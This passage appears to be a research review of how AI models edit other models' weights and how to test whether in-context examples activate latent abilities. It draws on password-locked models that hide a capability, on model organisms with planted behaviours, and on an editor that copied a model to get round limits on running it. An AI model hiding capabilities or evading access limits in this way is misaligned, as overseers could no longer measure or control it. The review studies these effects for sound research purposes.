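Conventional fine-tuning on the same 16 examples scored 86.5 to 88.2 percent, depending on the method. The finished edits were about as good, and no difference was statistically reliable. If unfinished runs are counted, though, Opus falls below fine-tuning, which always finishes. Gemini also had 150 turns, while the others had 80. When limited to 80, it finished only one of six runs.

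### One edited unit as a key and a value

Another language model classified the editors' explanations of what they had done. In 89 of 138 runs, the main strategy was to write in the task vector, the shift that demonstrations cause in the residual stream. The editors usually measured this shift first, by running the model with and without demonstrations. Nobody checked the classification by hand, but Skianis and Likas also examined the changed weights themselves. Of 87 finished runs on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 32 had written units of the following kind into an MLP:

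$$\underset{\text{state at the last token}}{x}\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{key: is this the test format?}\ }\;\underset{\text{1 if yes, near 0 if no}}{s}\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{value: the task vector}\ }\;\underset{\text{added to the stream}}{s\,v}$$

The unit is an ordinary gated neuron that did almost nothing before the edit. The editor sets both of its input vectors to $\alpha k$, where $k$ is a direction that detects the end of an "Input:/Output:" prompt and $\alpha$ is a scale. It sets the output vector to the task vector $v$, divided by a constant. With $g$ as the neuron's gating function, the strength is

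$$s=\frac{g(\alpha\,k\cdot x)\;(\alpha\,k\cdot x)}{\alpha\,g(\alpha)},\qquad g(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When $k\cdot x$ is 1, the strength $s$ is 1 and the unit adds the whole task vector. With $\alpha=10$, a partial match of 0.5 gives a strength of 0.25, and a match of 0.1 gives 0.007. The unit therefore adds almost nothing on ordinary text. Each input or output vector in this model has 896 numbers, so a unit's three vectors have 2,688 in total.

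The key responds to the prompt's format but hardly distinguishes one task from another. Skianis and Likas measured the largest units in 23 working runs and found a median activation of 6.1 when the prompt posed the task the units were written for, 4.0 when it posed one of the other tasks, and zero for ordinary text. A unit written for antonyms would therefore also respond when someone used the same format to ask for a capital city. The unit's value is what makes the model give an antonym.

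The researchers also tested whether the readable part of an edit accounts for its accuracy. They applied that part alone for 47 edits of this or a similar kind. It kept at least 90 percent of the accuracy in 37 cases, including 28 in which the readable part was the whole edit. In five of the other ten, the edit contained a readable unit, but the accuracy came from the remaining changes. Finding a readable unit in the weights is therefore not enough to show that the model depends on it.

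### New wordings and borrowed knowledge

When the test used a question-and-answer wording instead, the accuracy of Fable's edited models fell to 13 percent, because the key detects a format that the new wording lacks. Demonstrations in the prompt still gave 89 percent accuracy.

The edits did poorly on other wordings partly because the instructions specified exactly which format would count. In another test, Skianis and Likas showed Astra four wordings and said that it would be scored on all of them. Average accuracy across the four rose from 32 to 78 percent, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 percent. But on five wordings that Astra had not been shown, its edits reached only 20.9 percent, about the same as fine-tuned models and far below the 79.9 percent reached with demonstrations.

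The editing models also had prior knowledge of the tasks. In about half of the runs, they wrote extra examples, which in one case covered 98 percent of the hidden test inputs. When they were limited to the 16 supplied examples, only Gemini's accuracy, at 85.8 percent, stayed close to that of fine-tuning. Astra's was 81.0 percent, and Fable's, measured on a single set of examples, was 79.5 percent.

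In the most revealing version, Gemini received a sentence describing the task and the test inputs without their answers. It got all of those inputs right. On new inputs, it still scored 100 percent for the two arithmetic tasks, where it had written a general rule, but between 0 and 17 percent for antonyms, capitals and translation, where it had stored the answers one by one.

### Why a working edit can differ from the model's own mechanism

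When a prompt contains demonstrations, attention heads must compute a task vector from them every time. The edited model already stores that vector in an MLP. This kind of edit is good evidence that later layers can turn the task vector into an answer, but it bypasses the weights that would have computed the vector. Astra changed no attention components when it edited Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base.

Similar answers do not settle the question either. The edited models gave the same output as the model with demonstrations on 83 to 85 percent of test items, but two models that are each right about 89 percent of the time must agree on at least 78 percent. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence, but when the demonstrations led to a wrong answer, the edited models repeated it only 12 to 20 percent of the time, about as often as fine-tuned models did.

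Some edits clearly used another method. To make Qwen2.5-7B count the letters in a word, Gemini calculated the letter count of every token in the vocabulary from its spelling and wrote the counts into the model. The edited model was right 100 percent of the time, compared with 85.7 percent for demonstrations, and the edit shifted the residual stream in a direction that had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the shift from demonstrations. In a past-tense run, Fable found a wording that the unedited model already answered correctly, then changed the weights so the model would treat the test format like that wording.

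An editing model that is free to choose a design may not build anything like a transformer. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to write networks that answer multiple-choice science questions. All three wrote a table of facts and a fixed procedure for looking them up. Claude Opus 5.5's best table scored 54.4 percent, while its small transformers averaged 36.1 percent. An editing model picks a design that it can write and check line by line, and that design need not resemble what training produces.

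### Understanding or search

A language model that can test many edits to another model's weights may find one that works without understanding why it works. Barry argues that Astra spent most of its eight hours on Qwen choosing, by trial and error, which weights to change and by how much. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, did this in a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. Limits on running the model do not always prevent this kind of search. When Skianis and Likas asked Gemini to edit a model, Gemini wrote its own version of the model and tested changes on that.

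An experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights also included testing. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and the best of the other three raised its maths score from 57.2 to 63.8 percent.

Astra wrote game-playing networks in a single reply with no way to test them, so it could not have found their weights by trial and error. Goworek and colleagues also asked for versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else, with the board mirrored or upside down, and Astra's networks scored as well on these as on the normal game. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated the standard Breakout network back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

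But Astra had written that network as a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas training leaves almost no weights at zero. Astra's networks correctly identified 50 percent of handwritten digits, which no short set of rules can describe. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit identifies 82 percent, and a trained network identifies 97 percent. The editor understands a network that it could have designed, but it is still far from understanding one produced by training.

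Some researchers see Astra as applying familiar research methods. Neel Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, called it "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". Fazl Barez said in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. The runs that Skianis and Likas studied fit this view. In 95 of the 138 runs, the editors used the terms "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted, having recognised a known idea and checked that it applied.

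Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tried to separate understanding from search by controlling access. Their benchmark has 42 tasks. Editors work in a sealed environment that counts every run of the network, and software flags attempts to get around the limits. The score is

$$S=G\,e^{-2.23D}\left(1-0.1u\right)\left(1-0.1c\right)$$

where $G$ is the success on the task, $D$ the damage to other abilities, and $u$ and $c$ the costs of the edit and of the computing, each between 0 and 1. An editor that fully succeeds ($G=1$) but lowers other abilities by 10 percent, with both costs at 0.5, scores $0.80\times0.95\times0.95=0.72$.

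| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Say what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repair a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognise an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Write a network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

These scores are lower bounds, because flagged runs count as zero until someone reviews them, and GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. As in the other studies, editors did well at reading small networks and writing new ones, but none came close to a gradient-trained fix when repairing a language model.

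The impossible edits are the most relevant to in-context learning. An editor has to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has one that something is blocking, as Qwen did with maths. All three Claude models that Marasini and colleagues tested scored about 0.5, roughly chance. Current editors therefore cannot reliably tell from the weights whether a model has a latent ability that examples could activate.

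## How to test whether examples activate an ability already in the weights

Demonstrations could make a model better at a task for three quite different reasons.

Under the selection hypothesis, the weights already contain a computation that gives the right answers, and the demonstrations activate it. The hypothesis is wrong if a model known to lack the ability improves just as much from the same demonstrations.

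According to the construction hypothesis, the model works out the mapping from inputs to answers while it reads the prompt. The hypothesis is wrong if the examples still help when their answers no longer match their inputs.

Under the format hypothesis, the model could already tell right answers from wrong ones, and the demonstrations only show it how to write its answer. The hypothesis is wrong if demonstrations make the right answer more probable relative to the other permitted answers.

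Accuracy alone isn't enough to decide between the hypotheses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent ability can at first perform exactly like one without it, and that both can improve with more data. They were writing about fine-tuning, but the same is true of prompts. The hypotheses predict different results in other tests.

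| Test | Selection | Construction | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Correct on every kind of input the ability covers, including kinds the demonstrations left out | Correct only where the demonstrations settle the answer | Written correctly, but ranked no better than before |
| Flipped labels | Keeps to the usual labels | Follows the flipped labels | Keeps to the usual labels |
| Vector injection, with no demonstrations in the prompt | Gives right answers to new inputs | Works only if the vector carries that prompt's own mapping | Gives the right form without improving the ranking |
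| Ablation | Removing the parts that compute the answer also does harm when an instruction sets the task | Removing the parts that read the demonstrated answers does harm, but an instruction still works | Makes all permitted answers less probable but keeps their order |
| Weight edits | Writing in one fixed signal is enough, even for new inputs | The edit has to contain the mapping itself | Changing how the model writes answers is enough |

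Different hypotheses can be true of different steps in one task. In the steak prompt, the knowledge that a steak is food comes from the weights, while the label "foo" for food comes only from the prompt. Researchers therefore have to say which step they are testing.

### Separating the demonstrations from the meaning of the labels

Gao and Gao found a way to measure how much of an answer comes from the demonstrations and how much from what the label words mean. They gave each model twelve demonstrations with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then the same prompt with the two labels exchanged. In both cases, the margin is for the label that the demonstrations call for. If $R$ is the part that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows word meaning, the two add up with natural labels and oppose each other with flipped ones:

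$$\text{natural}=R+P,\qquad \text{flipped}=R-P$$

In Qwen3-4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so

$$R=\frac{5.40+0.35}{2}\approx2.87,\qquad P=\frac{5.40-0.35}{2}\approx2.52$$

$R$ would be zero if the demonstrations taught only the format, because making both labels more probable by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. $R$ would also be zero if the model only recognised the task and gave the usual labels. $P$ would be zero if the model took the whole mapping from the prompt. Neither $R$ nor $P$ is close to zero, so none of the three hypotheses by itself explains the labelling step.

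The split assumes that the demonstrations have the same effect whether the labels are natural or flipped, which may not be true. If the demonstrations contributed 3.5 nats with natural labels and 2.2 with flipped ones, and word meaning contributed 1.9 and 1.85, the margins would still be 5.40 and 0.35. The two parts also seem not to be independent. With arbitrary labels, which have no relevant meaning, the same model's margin was only about 1.6 nats, well below the 2.87 attributed to the demonstrations when the labels were words. Gao and Gao's finding that meaningful labels engage more heads probably explains the difference.

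They repeated the measurement in four sizes of the Qwen3 base model and in the 4-billion-parameter instruct model. The instruct model's two margins below follow from its reported $R$ and $P$.

| Model | Natural labels | Flipped labels | $R$ | $P$ | $P/R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
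| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |
| 4 billion, instruct | 14.05 | 0.55 | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 |

In the smallest model the two parts cancel out. In the largest, the effect of the demonstrations is stronger by 1.05 nats, which makes the flipped label nearly three times as probable as the usual one. Wei, Lu and colleagues had described following flipped labels as something only large models do. Here, all four sizes had the readers, the brakes and the gate, and the change came from a gradual shift in their relative strength.

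It is less clear which part is responsible for the shift. Gao and Gao attribute it to the heads that hold back word meaning. The summed effects of removing these heads one at a time rise with each increase in model size, from 1.73 nats to 4.03, as does the flipped-label margin. But the readers' total effect also rises at each step, from 2.08 to 5.94 nats, and four models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

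Instruction tuning multiplied both $R$ and $P$ by about 2.5, though Gao and Gao had predicted that only $P$ would grow. They conclude that the training kept the circuit and strengthened the brakes around it. There is good evidence that the circuit survived, since the 189 heads they had named in the base model kept 79 percent of $R$ in the instruct model without the other heads, while a random set kept none. The evidence for stronger brakes is weaker. Removing the unnamed heads in layers 16 to 27 raised $P$ by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 in the base model, but a model that had simply become more confident in everything would show the same 2.5-fold increase. The ratio $P/R$ is a safer guide, and it hardly changed after instruction tuning.

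### Supplying a missing class by hand

Some labels never worked, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. One set depended on parity (odd or even), which the models did not represent in any linear form at the final arrow. To test whether the rest of the circuit still worked, Gao and Gao supplied the missing class by adding the direction $u$, which normally marks a sentence's class, to the activations at the query and at the labels of demonstrations in the same class as the query. Accuracy rose from 50 percent, which is chance, to 71 percent. Adding $u$ in only one of the two places had little effect, as did adding random directions, and adding $u$ at the wrong labels made the answers worse.

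The researchers had worked out the class of each item for the model, so it had not learned parity. The experiment shows that the lookup is already in the weights and works with a class that the model can't compute. A model can therefore fail to learn from demonstrations because it lacks one early step, even though every later step works.

The result also depends on how the researchers add the signal. In SmolLM3-3B, on classes of this kind, adding a fixed amount of $u$ at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the single-layer gain to 0.20 but increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. If Gao and Gao had tried only the doubled amount at one layer, they might have concluded that the later steps could barely use the class.

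### Choosing the task

A full test would start with a task whose right answers researchers can calculate and whose demonstrations fit only one rule. If the only demonstration is "2 → 4", both doubling and adding two fit, so an answer of 7 for an input of 5 isn't evidence that the model can't double. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of which parts of a concept models recover from demonstrations, checks that the demonstrations fit only one concept.

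Several versions of the task would be better than one. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a familiar routine, combining familiar rules, and inferring a new rule, and proposes keeping the objects and movements the same across all three. It also defines novelty relative to training data that the researchers control. Combining familiar rules is the case that is hard to match to any one of the three hypotheses, because the rules are already in the weights but the prompt determines how they are combined.

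The demonstrations must not give away the test answers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that themselves provide the capability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to translate as a professional would, but not include a French–English dictionary. Sixteen translated word pairs are in effect a small dictionary, so if the test used those same words, the model could copy every answer and its high accuracy would look like an activated ability.

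### A model with the ability and a model without it

Showing that a model lacks an ability is hard under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because nobody can try every prompt. Researchers can get around this by building some models that have the ability and others that lack it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not.

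One of their tasks suits this test. They invented 32 functions, each turning four numbers into four others, and trained small transformers with 18 million parameters to apply them in sequence. For 16 of the functions, a locked model gave the right output only after the password. Without it, the model treated those functions as leaving the numbers unchanged. A comparison model could have the same design but train only on examples in which those 16 functions leave the numbers unchanged.

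Suppose that the locked model has accuracy $A_0$ without demonstrations and $A_n$ with $n$ of them, and that the comparison model has $B_0$ and $B_n$. The gain that depends on having the ability is

$$(A_n-A_0)-(B_n-B_0)$$

If demonstrations raise the locked model's score from 5 to 85 percent and the comparison model's from 5 to 35 percent, a model without the ability can gain 30 of the 80 points, and the other 50 depend on the ability.

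The locked model is only a positive control. Researchers know that its weights contain the ability and that the password switches it on, so they can use it to check whether their probes, injections and edits detect this. Success would not show that demonstrations switch on abilities in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a lock may be a simple condition, whereas natural abilities may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Their "demonstrations" were also training examples that changed the weights, so although a single one was often enough to recover most of a hidden ability to write long answers, that result is not evidence about examples in a prompt.

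Locking a model can also make the test misleading. For multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on prompts that already contained one correct example, so it learned to answer badly even after seeing a correct answer. If examples failed to help that model, this training could be the reason.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers plant the ability. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour. Each had about a billion parameters and was trained to show one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. The researchers matched how often models with the same quirk showed it. Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, still identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the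 time in directly trained models but 16.3 percent of the time in models of the same design that had learned it by imitating another model's replies. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so noise alone does not explain the gap.

A probe that works on one planted ability may be detecting traces of the training method used to plant it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models made in several ways and matching how strongly they show the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that these models should keep their general abilities and have natural-looking text and activations on ordinary prompts.

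### Probing before any demonstrations

Next, researchers would give each model prompts without demonstrations and probe for the information the task depends on, such as whether a sentence is about food. If the probe succeeds on held-out prompts, the demonstrations were not needed to create that information. The model without the ability provides a baseline for what a probe can extract from the input alone.

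A probe's high accuracy on ordinary prompts can depend partly on their wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for the kinds of capability a request calls for, along three axes. The probe got all three right for 94 percent of ordinary requests but only 60 percent of those with misleading wording. A bag-of-words classifier fell from 83 to 39 percent, so the probe was detecting more than vocabulary, though vocabulary had helped it. When the model was given four examples and asked to classify the ordinary requests in words, it scored only 68 percent, which shows that information can be easy to read from the activations without reaching the answer.

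A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The information may be in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or the model may compute it only once demonstrations make it relevant. Gao and Gao describe the link between classes the probe can't read and labels that never work as only a correlation.

### Varying the demonstrations

With the baseline in place, researchers would vary the number of demonstrations from zero to about 32, and repeat each condition with random, flipped and invented labels. They should record the probability of every permitted answer as well as accuracy. Donoway and colleagues give a measure that can be adapted for this. In their setting, a model updates its weights after each training example. For a prompt, let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th answer (minus its log-probability) given the demonstrations before it, and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ the average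 loss on new inputs after all $n$. The information gained from the demonstrations is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\ell_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose a model gives "foo" and "bar" a probability of 0.01 each before any demonstrations and 0.5 each after one. The loss falls from 4.61 to 0.69 and stays there, so the sum is 3.92 nats, but the model is still guessing between the two labels. If researchers count only those two labels and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, every loss is 0.69 and the sum is zero, because the model learned only the format. Donoway and colleagues likewise find that learning a format shows up as a brief early effect, separate from gaining an ability.

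A sudden jump in accuracy is easily misread as evidence that the examples activated an existing ability. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about a rule, so a model that was constructing the rule from the examples could also jump. In Qwen3-4B, the gate that opens when a label repeats accounts for at least part of the jump between one demonstration per class and two. Researchers could test for this effect by repeating labels without adding information about the rule.

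Researchers could also keep the number of demonstrations fixed and vary how many are informative. Wang and colleagues used two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one, so that the task was neither trivial nor impossible, and moved the unambiguous ones around the prompt to separate the effect of content from that of position. If accuracy depends on the total number of demonstrations, the model is probably learning format. If it depends on the number of informative ones, the format hypothesis is less likely, but selection and construction both remain possible.

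### Injecting a vector and removing components

Injection tests whether the signal that demonstrations produce can activate the ability without the demonstrations. Researchers would take an activation vector from prompts with demonstrations and add it to both models' activations on plain prompts. If the vector activates the planted ability but doesn't help the model without it, the computation that produces the answers must lie in the weights of the model with the planted ability.

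The usual way of scoring injections can overstate how well a vector works. Wang and colleagues try many layers and strengths and report the best accuracy, which is reasonable for comparing vectors, but with enough combinations an ineffective vector can score well by chance. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of inputs and reporting accuracy on another avoids this. A failed injection is also ambiguous. In Gao and Gao's circuit, the readers copy labels from earlier positions, and a plain prompt has none, so a vector injected at the final arrow could fail even if the lookup is intact.

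The most useful ablation experiment compares demonstrations with a written instruction for the same task. If the selection hypothesis is right, both should depend on a shared set of later components. Researchers should remove these components in groups, because other heads can compensate for the loss of a single one.

The choice of replacement for a missing component can reverse a test's result. When Gao and Gao first ran their named heads alone on prompts with word labels, they took the other heads' outputs from the next prompt in their file. That prompt had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacement outputs carried the opposite mapping. After they matched the labels, one of their conclusions about SmolLM3 reversed. So a large drop in accuracy may come from the replacement rather than the loss of the component.

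### Editing the weights

A weight edit can make the test stricter, because the signal must work without anyone intervening while the model runs. Skianis and Likas wrote a script that measures a task vector and stores it in one MLP unit of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with no language model choosing the edit. The table gives percent accuracy on new inputs.

| Task | 16 demonstrations in the prompt | Scripted edit, no demonstrations |
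|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 93.6 | 83.9 |
| Capital cities | 97.0 | 90.4 |
| Past tense | 93.8 | 82.3 |
| English to French | 86.8 | 37.5 |
| Doubling a number | 80.6 | 1.4 |
| Adding seven | 83.9 | 0.0 |

One stored vector can't contain the capitals of countries that were not in the examples, so those capitals must already be in the weights. This is strong evidence that the examples select an existing ability in the first two tasks. The model may also have a latent ability to add seven, but fail because that ability needs a signal that varies with the number and the script stores the same vector for every input. The arithmetic failures therefore don't show that the model constructs those rules from the prompt.

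Edits by a capable language model are much harder to interpret, because the editor may supply the ability. Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon a description of each task and 16 inputs with the answers deleted. The edited model scored 94 percent on the test inputs when Gemini finished its edits, and 83 percent when unfinished runs were included. Its success therefore need not come from the examples or from anything it knew before the edit. A scripted edit avoids this problem, and a random edit of the same size and shape shows how much an arbitrary change to those weights would do.

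### Retesting with new wordings

Finally, researchers would repeat the test with wordings they had not used to choose a probe, vector, group of heads or edit. When Skianis and Likas switched to a question-and-answer wording, a small fine-tuning update still gave 48 percent accuracy, compared with 13 percent for Claude Fable 5.1's edits.

The edited model may have a general ability despite the 13 percent, because the edits respond to one prompt format and the new wording may not have triggered them. Injecting the stored vector directly into the new prompts would distinguish a missing ability from a failed trigger. If this restored the answers, only the trigger had failed. Good results on a new wording can also mislead if the editor was given that wording in advance, as in the runs where Skianis and Likas gave the editor four wordings and scored it on all of them.

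### A goal that the user does not state

The same design could test whether examples help a model act on an unstated wish. Each demonstration would pair a message with a suitable reply. Half the messages would be about a present for a relative and get appreciation, and the other half would be about a portfolio entry and get criticism. The test messages would describe other situations, such as a difficult week at work.

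If the demonstrations activate an existing ability to act on inferred wishes, the model should also get better at distinguishing people who want support from people who want practical help, even though no demonstration involved either. If the model instead constructs a mapping from the demonstrations, it should also follow reversed ones, criticising the presents and praising the portfolios. If it learns only a format, it should copy the style of the replies without matching them to what each sender wants. Researchers would have to score replies to both kinds of message, because a model that stopped giving feedback would get a perfect score on the messages about presents.

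They should also score whole replies. In Kwon's test on Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between steering towards evaluation and steering towards recognition was 14 replies out of 24, but it fell to 4 when replies could run to 100 tokens, as the model drifted back to offering feedback. They should also choose test messages that the model handles badly without help. Kwon found that models ignored unstated wishes less often than stated ones, possibly because a mention of a birthday present already prompts a warm reply.

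The hardest part would be finding a model that lacks the ability, because even base models represent the stated wishes that Kwon tested. Researchers could instead invent a custom, such as a festival where people hope to hear what is wrong with the presents they have made. They would train one model on invented documents about the festival, one of the training methods that Szablewski and colleagues compared, and leave those documents out of a second model's training. Only the first model could infer from "it's for the festival" that the sender wants criticism.

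No published study appears to have completed the full sequence on one set of models, even for simple labels. For unstated goals, most of the steps are still missing.

| Step | What researchers have done for unstated goals |
|---|---|
| Messages with known wishes | Kwon wrote several sets |
| Models with and without a planted ability | None |
| Probe before demonstrations | Kwon, in six models |
| Vary the number of demonstrations | None |
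| Inject a direction | Kwon: it worked on a few hand-written messages, but did no better than random directions for support and help |
| Remove groups of components | None; Kwon removed single heads, for a stated wish |
| Edit weights | None |
| New wordings | Kwon, for the probe and a small steering test |

Researchers could start the group ablations with Kwon's paired messages about the birdhouse instead of writing new ones. The messages in each pair end in identical words, so heads that attend to the earlier clause can be patched from one message to the other and tested in groups, as Gao and Gao did with their labelled sentences.
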